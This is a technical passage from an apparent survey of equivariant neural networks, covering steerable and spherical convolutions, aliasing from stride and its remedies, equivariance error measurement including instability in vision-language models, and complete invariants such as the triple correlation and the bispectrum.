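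Every kernel in a network with only frequency-0 features must be round, because the exponent is always zero. Weiler and Cesa trained one such network on rotated handwritten digits, and it misclassified 5.21 percent of the test set, compared with 2.87 percent for an ordinary convolutional network.

Complex notation makes some of the available kernels easy to miss. Taking the complex conjugate of a feature reverses the sign of its frequency, so a layer that treats a feature as two real numbers can also use kernels with the factor $e^{i(m_{\text{out}}+m_{\text{in}})\varphi}$. The Harmonic Networks of Worrall and colleagues (2017) left these kernels out. In Weiler and Cesa's reimplementation, networks without them had higher average error in all twelve comparisons, although the gap on rotated digits was only about 0.1 percentage points.

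The software builds $R(r)$ from a few blurred rings. A 5 × 5 kernel has rings at radii 1 and 2, so each pair of complex features needs at most two complex weights for each permitted angular factor, compared with 25 in an unconstrained kernel. The inner ring crosses too few pixels to represent fast angular variation, so the software discards high angular frequencies there to limit aliasing. On a square grid, equivariance is exact only for quarter turns and reflections.

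### Spheres and volumes

Finite groups can approximate continuous rotations less finely in three dimensions than in the plane. A designer can divide a full turn of the plane into as many equal steps as computing resources allow, but the largest finite group of spatial rotations without a preferred axis, the group that maps an icosahedron onto itself, has only 60 elements. Esteves lists networks built on this group and on the 24 rotations of a cube.

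In three dimensions, spherical harmonics replace $e^{im\varphi}$. These are functions on the sphere, grouped by degree $\ell=0,1,2,\dots$, with $2\ell+1$ functions in each degree. Rotating one gives a linear combination of functions of the same degree, so a feature of degree $\ell$ is a list of $2\ell+1$ numbers, which a rotation $g$ multiplies by a matrix $\rho_\ell(g)$. A feature of degree 0 is a single number that rotation leaves unchanged, a feature of degree 1 is a vector with three components, and the five numbers of a degree 2 feature can describe how an object stretches in different directions. One complex number per feature is no longer enough, because multiplying by numbers can't reproduce the way the result of successive rotations in space depends on their order.

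A panoramic camera records an image on a sphere, and turning the camera rotates the image. The spherical network of Cohen, Geiger, Köhler and Welling (2018) compares such an image $f$ with a filter $k$ in every rotation:

$$(f\star k)(g)=\int_{S^2}k(g^{-1}x)\,f(x)\,dx.$$

The output depends on three angles, two for the position of the filter's centre and one for its rotation about that centre, so later layers work with functions on SO(3). Expanding the image and filter in spherical harmonics makes it possible to compute the output without evaluating each rotation separately. For each degree, every output coefficient is the product of one filter coefficient and one image coefficient.

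Esteves and co-workers designed a network that needs less computation because its features stay on the sphere. Its convolution averages the filter over all rotations about the filter's own axis, which leaves only a pattern of rings around that axis, and training sets one number per spherical harmonic degree. Up to degree 10, a feature map on the sphere has 121 coefficients, while one on SO(3) has 1,771. The symmetric filters make the network less expressive, much as circularly symmetric kernels do in the plane.

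For volumes such as medical scans, the 3D steerable network of Weiler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) uses the same kernel constraint as in the plane. Solving it in 3D also requires the Clebsch–Gordan coefficients. These are fixed numbers that regroup the products of every entry of a degree-$\ell_1$ feature with every entry of a degree-$\ell_2$ feature into one feature of each degree from $|\ell_1-\ell_2|$ to $\ell_1+\ell_2$. For example, the nine products of the entries of two 3D vectors regroup into the dot product (one number), the cross product (three) and a degree-2 feature (five).

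Esteves applies this rule to the entries of the kernel matrix. They regroup into pieces, and the constraint forces each piece to be a free radial function times the spherical harmonics of its degree. A kernel from degree $\ell_{\text{in}}$ to degree $\ell_{\text{out}}$ thus has $2\min(\ell_{\text{in}},\ell_{\text{out}})+1$ radial functions to learn. From arrows to arrows there are three. If $\hat{x}$ is the unit vector pointing from the kernel's centre to the arrow $v$, then

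$$k(x)v=R_0(r)\,v+R_1(r)\,\hat{x}\times v+R_2(r)\big(\hat{x}(\hat{x}\cdot v)-\tfrac13 v\big).$$

Enumerating rotations in space is still practical if the kernel factorises into a position part times a rotation part, because the layer can then apply the two parts one after the other. Chen and colleagues used this shortcut with the 60 icosahedral rotations, and Poulenard and colleagues later justified it. With 27 neighbouring positions, one output value takes 87 multiplications per channel (27 + 60) instead of 1,620 (27 × 60). General kernels are sums of such products, so the saving shrinks as the number of terms grows.

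### Nonlinearities that respect the group

Replacing negative values with zero commutes with the quarter turns of a p4 network, because those turns only move numbers between slots. A continuous rotation mixes the components of an arrow, so the order of rotating and replacing matters. For example, replacing the negative component of the arrow (3, −4) with zero gives (3, 0), and a counterclockwise quarter turn then gives (0, 3). Turning first gives (4, 3), which has no negative components and so stays as it is. The two results also differ in length, 3 and 5 respectively.

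One substitute changes only the length of the feature. The norm nonlinearity is

$$z\mapsto \eta(|z|)\,\frac{z}{|z|},\qquad\text{for example}\quad \eta(|z|)=\max(|z|-b,\,0),$$

with a learned threshold $b$. With $b=2$, the arrow (3, −4) shrinks from length 5 to length 3 and keeps its direction. Since rotation preserves length, the operation commutes with every rotation.

A gated nonlinearity multiplies the feature by a gate $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is a frequency-0 feature that the network computes separately. The gate lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't change under rotation. It can suppress a long feature because of what surrounds it, while a norm nonlinearity can suppress a feature only for being short. The gates require extra channels.

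Neither operation changes a feature's frequency, and a linear map at a single point can't turn frequency 1 into frequency 2. A network built from these operations can make that change only by combining values from neighbouring points. In the plane, multiplying two features changes the frequency at a single point, because their frequencies add. The Clebsch–Gordan product plays the same role in three dimensions. Kondor, Lin and Trivedi (2018) made it the only nonlinearity in their spherical network, so the network can work with harmonic coefficients throughout.

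Fourier-based nonlinearities apply a familiar pointwise function to sampled values. The network treats its features as Fourier coefficients of a function over rotations, evaluates this function at sample rotations, sets negative values to zero and transforms the result back into Fourier coefficients. The spherical network of Cohen and colleagues uses this method, and Poulenard and colleagues derive a version for networks on three-dimensional point clouds.

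The result is approximate because the number of samples is finite. Suppose the function over plane rotations is $\cos(\theta-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the orientation of the image. After negative values are set to zero, the function's average over all rotations should be $1/\pi\approx0.318$ for every $\alpha$. With four samples, the average is 0.25 at $\alpha=0$ and 0.354 at 45 degrees. With eight samples, it ranges only from 0.302 to 0.327. The sharp corner at zero creates high frequencies, which appear as low frequencies when there are too few samples. More samples reduce this effect, a form of aliasing, but require more computation.

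### Why equivariant linear layers must be convolutions

The previous section showed that an equivariant linear layer acting on functions on a group must be a correlation. Kondor and Trivedi (2018) extend this to features on other spaces, such as the sphere. They prove that a network is equivariant if and only if every layer is a generalised convolution, provided that each layer is a linear map followed by a pointwise nonlinearity and that the group can move any point in a layer's space to any other. The theorem also assumes a compact group, which includes rotations but not the shifts of an infinite plane, though they note that shifts need only small modifications.

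"Equivariant" here means that the values in every layer transform in the prescribed way. The theorem doesn't apply to a network that is equivariant only from input to final output, for example because it averages over rotated copies of the image or has learned the symmetry from data. The theorem also assumes that the group moves values between points without mixing the channels at a point, which excludes vector fields.

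Cohen, Geiger and Weiler (2019) removed this last restriction. In Esteves's account of their result, every equivariant linear map between such features is a cross-correlation whose kernel satisfies a constraint like the one above. According to Kumagai and Sannai, the group must be locally compact, which allows shifts, and unimodular, meaning that one measure of volume on the group stays the same under multiplication from either side. The group must also be able to move any point to any other. Rotations about the centre of an image cannot do this without shifts, because no rotation takes a pixel near the centre to one near the edge. A layer that is equivariant only to those rotations can use different weights at different radii.

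These results show which linear layers are available, but not whether a stack of them can approximate every equivariant function. Yarotsky (2018) proved that convolution-like networks can do so for shifts in any dimension, and for shifts combined with rotations in the plane. Kumagai and Sannai's theorem, which converts a fully connected network into a group-convolutional one, also holds for infinite and non-compact groups, including groups that cannot move every point to every other point. It requires inputs from a compact set and an activation function with bounded steepness. Their networks apply an ordinary activation function to each value, so the proof doesn't cover vector features with norm or gated nonlinearities.

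### The benchmark of 2019

The theory of steerable networks gives no reason to prefer one group or nonlinearity over another, so Weiler and Cesa compared 57 networks on handwritten digits. They used three versions of the data, each with 12,000 training and 50,000 test images: upright digits, randomly rotated digits, and digits both rotated and reflected. The networks all had about the same number of parameters and were trained with the transformations present in their data. Each test error is an average over at least six training runs.

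| Network | Upright | Rotated | Rotated and reflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 0.91% | 2.87% | 5.53% |
| Group convolution, 4 rotations | 0.99% | 1.02% | 2.40% |
| Group convolution, 16 rotations | 0.95% | 0.82% | 1.93% |
| Group convolution, 16 rotations and reflections | 1.68% | 1.65% | 1.62% |
| All rotations, frequencies up to 3, norm nonlinearity | 1.27% | 1.38% | 3.02% |
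| All rotations, frequencies up to 3, gated nonlinearity | 1.10% | 1.09% | 2.37% |

The networks that cover every rotation did worse than those that use only 16. Replacing the norm nonlinearity with a gate closed about half the gap on rotated digits, and the best gated variant reached 1.01 percent error. The remaining gap is probably due to restricted nonlinearities and features, since the networks that cover every rotation have the more complete symmetry. A group feature map can hold any function of the 16 rotations and works with an ordinary activation function. Adding more rotations stopped helping after 8 to 12. However, the comparison matched parameter counts but not computation, and error rates of 0.82 and 1.01 percent differ by only 95 digits out of 50,000.

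Too much symmetry also reduced accuracy. The network with reflections performed about equally on all three datasets, because it cannot use the difference between a digit and its mirror image even where that difference is informative. Weiler and Cesa therefore made the early layers equivariant to the larger group and the later layers to a smaller one. On upright digits, a network equivariant to 16 rotations and reflections in its first five layers and only to shifts afterwards had an error of 0.68 percent, compared with 1.68 percent when every layer kept the full symmetry.

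The same approach worked on photographs from STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images of 96 × 96 pixels. An ordinary network with 11 million parameters misclassified 12.74 percent of the test images. Weiler and Cesa replaced its convolutions with group convolutions that were equivariant to eight rotations and reflections in the early layers, four rotations and reflections in the middle layers, and reflections alone in the last layers. This network had 12 million parameters and an error of 9.80 percent. A smaller version, with about as many channels and the same computation as the ordinary network, had 4.2 million parameters and an error of 10.57 percent.

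## How sampling and striding break equivariance

The proofs so far assume that a layer computes an output at every position and that each transformation maps the grid onto itself. Most image networks violate the first assumption because they drop positions from layer to layer to save memory and computation. As a result, a network's answer can change when the image moves by one pixel. Rotating an image by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees violates the second assumption.

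### Stride and aliasing

Max pooling with a window and stride of 2 divides a row of values into pairs and keeps the larger value of each pair. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives the example of the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which pools to 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one place and wraps around, every pair contains a 1, so the output is 1, 1, 1, 1, which isn't a shifted copy of the first output. Averaging over positions at the end of the network doesn't remove the difference, because the averages are 0.5 and 1.

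Pooling has two steps. The first takes the maximum of each value and its right-hand neighbour, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and commutes with shifts. The second keeps every other entry. Starting from the first entry gives 0, 1, 0, 1, starting from the second gives 1, 1, 1, 1, and shifting the input by one place switches the output from one to the other. Shifting the input by two places only moves the output by one. Each further layer with stride 2 doubles this input shift, so after five stride-2 layers in total, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are guaranteed to move the output without otherwise changing it.

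Signal processing describes the same problem in terms of frequency. A row of $M$ samples can represent at most $M/2$ cycles of a repeating pattern. A finer pattern gives the same samples as some coarser one, an effect called aliasing. Suppose a row of 16 pixels contains 6 cycles of light and dark. Keeping every second pixel leaves 8 samples, which can represent at most 4 cycles, so the 6 cycles appear as 2. If the image moves one pixel to the right, this false pattern moves three original pixels to the left, just as wheels in films can seem to turn backwards.

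### One-pixel shifts in trained networks

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often this changes a network's prediction. They compared the top class chosen by six pretrained networks before and after a one-pixel change to 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. In one test they cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and then moved the square by one pixel. In another they shrank the whole photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.

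The test applied one fixed shift that a person can't see, without searching for a harmful one. A widely used version of ResNet50 changed its prediction for 14 percent of the cropped images and 29 percent of the shrunken ones. Another version, trained with different software, changed its prediction for 6 percent and 20 percent, respectively.

Training on randomly cropped images had taught the networks some invariance, but mainly for images that resembled the training set. Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the features of intermediate layers. With features from early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the prediction less than 5 percent of the time. The rate rose with depth, as expected if each stride further reduces equivariance.

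### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it, which removes patterns too fine for the new grid. Zhang's method computes the maximum at every position, blurs the result and then drops positions. In the example, the blur replaces each maximum with the sum of a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour. After positions are dropped, the original row gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted row gives 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The outputs are now closer, and both average 0.75.

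On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet50 gave two randomly shifted crops of the same image the same class 89.2 percent of the time. Adding a blur five pixels wide raised this consistency to 91.3 percent. It also raised accuracy from 76.2 to 77.0 percent, although blurring discards information. Zhang suggests that the blur acts as a regulariser, discouraging the network from fitting accidental details of the training images. In a VGG network for 32 × 32 images, even the widest blur tested added only 12.3 percent to the running time.

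The gain in consistency is also small because of the nonlinearity. Azulay and Weiss consider a single 1 in a row of zeros. Blurring the row with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value leaves 4, 4. If the 1 starts one place further left, the result is 1, 6, 1. Both results add up to 8, but a threshold of 5 removes everything from the first and leaves the 6 in the second.

A perfect blur would not prevent this. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, analyse a cosine wave that needs no blurring because the coarser grid can already represent its frequency. If one cycle spans 16 pixels and we keep every second pixel, the samples sum to zero both before and after a one-pixel shift. Setting negative samples to zero changes the sums to 2.41 for the original wave and 2.61 for the shifted one.

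The mismatch appears because a one-pixel shift of the original image becomes a half-sample shift on the coarser grid of later layers, and nonlinearities do not commute with fractional shifts. As in the rotation example of the previous section, setting negative values to zero creates frequencies too high for the grid. Squaring the samples has a milder effect because it only doubles the frequency, and in this example the squared samples sum to 4 in both cases.

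When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred networks on shrunken photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15 percent of the time.

### Choosing the grid from the signal

Chaman and Dokmanić instead use the signal's values to choose which positions to keep. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, compares all the grids that a stride allows (with stride 2, two for a row and four for an image) and keeps the one whose values have the largest sum of squares. In the pooling example, the candidates are 0, 1, 0, 1, with a sum of squares of 2, and 1, 1, 1, 1, with a sum of squares of 4. Shifting the row swaps the candidates, but the method picks 1, 1, 1, 1 either way.

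The outputs for an image and its shifted copy are then identical up to a shift. Any pointwise nonlinearity preserves this match, and averaging over positions at the end makes the classifier exactly invariant, even before training. The table shows how often a ResNet-18 assigned an image and its shifted copy to the same class. Chaman and Dokmanić trained these networks without shifted images.

| Downsampling | CIFAR-10, wrap-around shifts | CIFAR-10, zero padding and shifted crops | ImageNet, wrap-around shifts |
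|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stride | 90.88% | 90.81% | 80.39% |
| Blur, 5 pixels wide | 98.19% | 95.13% | 87.88% |
| Adaptive grid | 100% | 95.12% | 100% |
| Adaptive grid and blur | 100% | 96.25% | 99.98% |

The middle column is closer to how a camera works. When a real image shifts, some pixels leave on one side and new ones enter on the other, while the zeros a network adds around the border stay in place. Each layer spreads these differences further inwards. Under these conditions, the adaptive grid alone did no better than the blur, at least for this architecture. Padding the image with enough zeros would solve the problem but take more memory and computation.

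The adaptive grid has a clear advantage in consistency on unfamiliar images. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, consistency under wrap-around shifts fell to 89.2 percent for the blurred network and 84.9 percent for an ordinary network trained on shifted images, but stayed at 100 percent for the adaptive network. The adaptive network's accuracy on those images was only 44.8 percent, so it often gave an image and its shifted copies the same wrong label.

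Computing the sums of squares increased the processing time for one ImageNet-sized image from 8.15 to 11.88 milliseconds, about 46 percent. On upright CIFAR-10 images, the adaptive grid improved accuracy from 92.0 to 94.0 percent, but the ordinary network reached 94.3 percent when trained on shifted images. The guarantee of exact shift invariance covers only whole-pixel shifts. When two grids have nearly equal sums, a slight change in pixel values can change which grid is chosen, so exact shift invariance does not imply stability against other changes.

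*Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) points out that the adaptive layer's output always shifts when its input does, but by an amount that depends on which grid the layer selected. A segmentation network has to correct for this when it enlarges its small feature maps at the end, and it can use the recorded choice of grid to put the values back in the right places. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the largest-sum rule with a learned one and keeps the exact guarantee.

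Removing subsampling altogether can also make a network shift-invariant. Azulay and Weiss trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached about 80 percent accuracy, and the one without subsampling was perfectly shift-invariant. But this takes much more computation on larger images. According to Zhang, it multiplies the computation in a VGG network by 4 in the second block of layers and by 256 in the fifth.

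### Rotations on and off the grid

Stride can also break equivariance to quarter turns, even though these turns map the pixel grid exactly onto itself. Pooling over 2 × 2 blocks divides a 6 × 6 image into nine blocks, and a quarter turn maps blocks onto blocks. On a 7 × 7 image, the same layer drops the last row and column. A quarter turn moves different pixels there, so the layer drops different content. In general, a layer with windows of width $k$ and stride $s$ treats all four sides of a square image alike only if $s$ divides $n-k$, where $n$ is the image width including any padding.

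According to *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023), a network is no longer guaranteed to be equivariant if even one layer fails this condition. Networks with such a layer became less equivariant during training and generalised significantly worse to unseen rotations than exactly equivariant networks. Choosing an image size that satisfies the condition at every layer avoids the problem.

Rotating an image by an angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees requires interpolation. If an image rotates by 45 degrees about its central pixel, the new value one step to the right of the centre comes from a point between four old pixels. Bilinear interpolation, the usual method, averages them with weights of about 0.50, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09, which blurs fine detail. In the extreme case, shifting a row of alternating ones and zeros by half a pixel with linear interpolation turns every value into 0.5,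 and no network can recover the stripes. A camera that physically turns samples the scene again, so it does not interpolate between pixels. Tests with digitally rotated images therefore measure the error from interpolation as well as the network's own error.

A finite group adds another error. A network with eight rotations has filters at multiples of 45 degrees and is proven equivariant only to rotations by those angles. The error is largest for an object at 22.5 degrees, halfway between two filters, and its size depends on how sharply the filters respond to angle. Suppose a filter's score is $\cos\theta$ when a feature is $\theta$ away from the filter's direction, as for the Gaussian derivative in the previous section. The maximum score over the eight copies is then 1 for a feature at 0 degrees and $\cos 22.5^\circ\approx0.92$ for one at 22.5 degrees. If the score is $\cos4\theta$ instead,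 the maximum falls from 1 to 0, because eight samples around the circle are too few for a score that varies this quickly. More rotations narrow the gaps between filters but require more computation, as described earlier.

Some networks also subsample rotations, for example keeping four of eight, which raises the same problem as stride. *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2021) constructs exactly equivariant subsampling for shifts and then for more general groups. *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-aliasing* (2025) extends the sampling theorem to finite groups, so a designer can blur over the group before dropping elements.

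### Measuring the error of each layer

Comparing predictions before and after a whole-pixel shift misses part of the problem. Without stride, a nonlinearity passes such a test perfectly and still fails for half a pixel. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure the response to an infinitesimally small transformation instead. Let $g_t$ be a shift or rotation by an amount $t$. The Lie derivative of a network $\Phi$ at an image $x$ is

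$$\mathcal{L}\Phi(x)=\frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}(T'_{g_t})^{-1}\,\Phi(T_{g_t}x).$$

To compute the Lie derivative $\mathcal{L}\Phi(x)$, one transforms the input by a small amount $t$, applies the network, undoes the transformation on the output and measures how fast the result changes with $t$. For an equivariant network, the result doesn't change. The local equivariance error is the squared length of $\mathcal{L}\Phi(x)$ divided by the number of outputs, averaged over a set of images.

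The derivative obeys a chain rule. For two layers,

$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi_2\circ\Phi_1)(x)=(\mathcal{L}\Phi_2)(\Phi_1(x))+J\,\mathcal{L}\Phi_1(x),$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the second layer responds to small changes in its input. The total error is thus a sum of contributions, one per layer, each amplified or damped by the layers after it.

Gruver and colleagues also calculate the error that aliasing causes. For a row whose component with $n$ cycles has strength $H_n$, and which appears with $\mathrm{Alias}(n)$ cycles after sampling, the squared error under shifts is

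$$(2\pi)^2\sum_n H_n^2\,\big(\mathrm{Alias}(n)-n\big)^2.$$

Components that the new grid can represent contribute nothing to the error. In the earlier example, 6 cycles appear as −2, where the minus sign indicates reversed motion, so the last factor is 64. Blurring reduces the error because it reduces $H_n$ for the high frequencies that the new grid cannot represent.

In the convolutional networks examined, much of the equivariance error came from downsampling and nonlinearities. The breakdown of this error by source in a ResNet-50 was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts, which suggests a common cause, and aliasing is the obvious candidate. In vision transformers, the largest contribution came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches.

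A comparison of 410 pretrained classifiers found that more accurate networks had lower equivariance error. Convolutional networks and transformers with equal accuracy did not differ significantly in this error. Some transformers had lower error than most convolutional networks, although convolution is supposed to provide shift equivariance by design. Blurring reduced the error of a ResNet-50, but larger models, more data and better training often reduced error more.

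The comparison has two limitations. First, the error is a derivative of class probabilities, which barely change when a network is very confident, so confidence may explain part of the link with accuracy. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because agreement between predicted classes under shifts of up to 10 pixels showed a similar trend. Second, the measure is local. A Lie derivative of zero at every possible image would imply invariance to arbitrarily large rotations, but a small value on upright photographs implies nothing about photographs turned on their side.

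### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Cutting an image into 16 × 16 patches amounts to a convolution with stride 16. A shift moves whole patches onto whole patches only if it is a multiple of 16 pixels in each direction, which is true of one shift in 256. Standard vision transformers also add a learned, position-dependent vector to each patch, so even those shifts can change the output.

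*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a transformer that avoids much of this error by using nonlinearities designed to limit aliasing and attention that commutes with shifts. Its predictions were about 99 percent consistent under wrap-around shifts by fractions of a pixel, a case adaptive sampling doesn't cover. It was also more robust to realistic shifts than similar models, but its added components require more computation.

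Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, still have this problem. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked such models questions with a fixed set of possible answers, then repeated them with slightly altered images. They shifted each image horizontally by up to 16 pixels, with wrap-around, and rotated it by 30 degrees in each direction. Moving a picture of butterflies two pixels to the left changed one model's answer from "yes" to "no".

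| Model | Answer changed under at least one shift | Answer changed under at least one rotation | Share of all shifted copies with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 15% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 17% | 17% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 24% | 30% | 8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 14% | 27% | 5% |

The first two rows come from 560 images and the others from a set of 7,600 questions, so small differences between them mean little. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both closed models, and the newer ones may be more stable. A few questions depend on orientation, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, so some changes under rotation may be legitimate.

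Aliasing in the image layers is probably only part of the cause. Rewording the butterfly question without changing its meaning also flipped the answer, which suggests instability elsewhere in the model. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that answers that stayed the same under all the alterations were much more likely to be correct. A system could therefore query a model with several shifted copies of an image and treat disagreement as a warning, though this requires running the model once per copy.

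## Complete invariants: the triple correlation and the bispectrum

Equivariant layers keep track of an object's pose, and the last layer has to discard it. Any invariant function gives equal values to signals in the same orbit. A complete invariant $I$ also gives different values to signals in different orbits, so for any two signals $f$ and $f'$,

$$I(f)=I(f')\quad\text{if and only if}\quad f'=L_hf\ \text{ for some } h \text{ in the group.}$$

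Such an invariant discards the pose and nothing else. The maximum over rotations, which most networks use, is far from complete.

### What common invariants lose

A signal on the group of three cyclic shifts is a list of three numbers, such as one filter's match scores at three rotations 120 degrees apart. A shift by one place moves the last number to the front and the others one place to the right. The orbit of (0, 1, 2) consists of (0, 1, 2), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0). The mirror image (0, 2, 1) lies in a different orbit.

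Both lists have a maximum of 2 and a mean of 1. A more detailed invariant is the autocorrelation, which multiplies the signal by a shifted copy of itself:

$$A(a)=\sum_g f(g)\,f(g+a).$$

Here $g+a$ wraps around at the end of the list. Both lists have the autocorrelation (5, 2, 2). Any signal has the same autocorrelation as its mirror image, because reflecting a signal turns $A(a)$ into $A(-a)$, and the two are always equal.

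The power spectrum has the same weakness. For a list of $n$ numbers, the Fourier coefficients are

$$F(k)=\sum_g f(g)\,e^{-2\pi i kg/n}.$$

Shifting the signal by $t$ places multiplies $F(k)$ by $e^{-2\pi i kt/n}$. This factor has magnitude 1, so the power spectrum $|F(k)|^2$ is invariant. It equals (9, 3, 3) for both (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1). *A novel set of rotationally and translationally invariant features for images* points out that the power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the autocorrelation, so the two contain the same information. Both lack the phases of the coefficients, which determine how the signal's component waves line up.

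### The triple correlation

The triple correlation multiplies three copies of the signal instead of two:

$$T(a,b)=\sum_g f(g)\,f(g+a)\,f(g+b).$$

The entry $T(0,1)$ is the sum of each number's square times its right-hand neighbour. For (0, 1, 2) the only nonzero term is $1^2\times2=2$. For (0, 2, 1) it is $2^2\times1=4$. The triple correlation separates the two lists because squaring only one of the neighbours makes their order matter.

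For a general finite group, the definition replaces addition by the group product:

$$T_f(a,b)=\sum_{g\in G} f(g)\,f(ga)\,f(gb).$$

To prove invariance, transform the signal by $h$, which turns $f(g)$ into $f(h^{-1}g)$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
T_{L_hf}(a,b)&=\sum_{g} f(h^{-1}g)\,f(h^{-1}ga)\,f(h^{-1}gb)\\
&=\sum_{g} f(g)\,f(ga)\,f(gb)=T_f(a,b).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line follows from replacing $g$ with $hg$, which only reorders the sum. The proof works for non-commutative groups because the transformation $h$ multiplies from the left and the offsets $a$ and $b$ from the right.

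The mean is a polynomial of degree one in the signal's values, the autocorrelation has degree two and the triple correlation has degree three. *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks* (Sanborn and Miolane, 2023) states that no polynomial invariant of lower degree is complete. However, the triple correlation takes a lot of computation, because it has $|G|^2$ entries, where $|G|$ is the number of group elements, and each entry is a sum of $|G|$ products. For the 24 rotations of a cube, there are 576 entries and 13,824 products. Swapping $a$ and $b$ gives the same entry, so only about half of the entries need to be computed.

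### Rebuilding a signal from its bispectrum

The bispectrum is the Fourier transform of the triple correlation in both offsets. For a real signal on a cyclic group,

$$
\begin{aligned}
B(k,l)&=\sum_{a,b}T(a,b)\,e^{-2\pi i(ka+lb)/n}\\
&=\sum_g f(g)\,e^{2\pi i(k+l)g/n}\,F(k)\,F(l)\\
&=F(k)\,F(l)\,F^*(k+l),
\end{aligned}
$$

where the star denotes the complex conjugate. A shift by $t$ multiplies the three factors by $e^{-2\pi ikt/n}$, $e^{-2\pi ilt/n}$ and $e^{2\pi i(k+l)t/n}$, whose product is 1. The individual phases change, but the relation between them survives.

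In the example, $F(1)$ is $\sqrt3\,e^{i150^\circ}$ for (0, 1, 2) and its conjugate for (0, 2, 1). The entry $B(1,1)$ is $3\sqrt3\,i$ for the first list and $-3\sqrt3\,i$ for the second.

We can now rebuild (0, 1, 2) from three entries of its bispectrum, $B(0,0)=27$, $B(0,1)=9$ and $B(1,1)=3\sqrt3\,i$:

1. $B(0,0)=F(0)^3$ gives $F(0)=3$.
2. $B(0,1)=F(0)\,|F(1)|^2$ gives $|F(1)|=\sqrt3$. The phase of $F(1)$ is unknown, so set it to zero for now.
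3. $B(1,1)=F(1)^2F^*(2)$ gives $F(2)=-\sqrt3\,i$.

For longer signals, the third step repeats, and each known coefficient gives the next:

$$F(k+1)=\left(\frac{B(1,k)}{F(1)\,F(k)}\right)^{*}.$$

A real signal must have $F(2)=F^*(1)$, but the values found so far don't satisfy this condition. Changing the phase of $F(1)$ by $\varphi$ changes the phase of $F(2)$ by $2\varphi$, and the condition then holds only for $\varphi$ = 30, 150 and 270 degrees. Transforming back gives (2, 0, 1), (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0), which is exactly the orbit of the original, so the choice among the three phases of $F(1)$ corresponds to the unknown shift.

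*The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion* (Mataigne, Mathe and colleagues, 2024) uses the same condition to choose the phase for any $n$. Exactly one angle from 0 up to, but not including, $360/n$ degrees makes the signal real. On a continuous circle, any phase corresponds to a rotation, so the correction is unnecessary. *Functional Multi-Target Detection via Bispectrum Inversion* (2026) therefore sets the phase of $F(1)$ to zero. It calls the step-by-step procedure frequency marching.

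In signal processing, the bispectrum can be used to recover a signal from many noisy copies with unknown shifts. Averaging the copies would blur the signal, but their bispectra don't depend on the shifts. An algorithm can therefore average the bispectra, correct for the noise and rebuild the signal. According to *Bispectrum Inversion with Application to Multireference Alignment* (2017), when the noise is strong, the number of copies must grow with the sixth power of the noise level, so doubling the noise level requires 64 times as many copies.

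If the group also contains reflections, (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1) belong to the same orbit, and a complete invariant must give them the same value. *The reflection invariant bispectrum* (2024) studies this case for signals on a circle. Invariants of degree two and three still separate generic signals, except possibly when the highest frequency is 3. These invariants do not determine the signs of the phase combinations, but choosing one sign fixes all the others. The two possible choices give mirror images.

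### Kakarala's theorem

On a non-commutative group, some irreducible representations consist of matrices larger than 1 × 1, so the Fourier coefficients are matrices too:

$$F_\rho=\sum_{g\in G} f(g)\,\rho(g)^\dagger,$$

where the dagger denotes the conjugate transpose. Transforming the signal by $h$ replaces $F_\rho$ by $F_\rho\,\rho(h)^\dagger$. The bispectrum has one matrix for each pair of irreducible representations:

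$$B_{\rho_1,\rho_2}=\big(F_{\rho_1}\otimes F_{\rho_2}\big)\,C\Big(\bigoplus_{\rho}F_\rho^\dagger\Big)C^\dagger.$$

The product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by every entry of the second. The matrix $C$ holds the Clebsch–Gordan coefficients, which regroup those products into irreducible pieces $\rho$. The sum $\bigoplus$ places the corresponding Fourier coefficients along the diagonal of one large matrix. Transforming the signal puts a factor $\rho(h)^\dagger$ next to a factor $\rho(h)$ for each piece, and the two cancel. For cyclic groups, all the matrices are single numbers, and the formula reduces to $F(k)F(l)F^*(k+l)$.

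Ramakrishna Kakarala proved in his 1992 doctoral thesis that this bispectrum is complete if every matrix $F_\rho$ is invertible. *The bispectrum as a source of phase-sensitive invariants for Fourier descriptors* (2009) gives a version of the theorem for any compact group, including all finite groups and the group of three-dimensional rotations. The theorem makes products of four or more coefficients unnecessary, as *The skew spectrum of functions on finite groups and their homogeneous spaces* (2007) notes.

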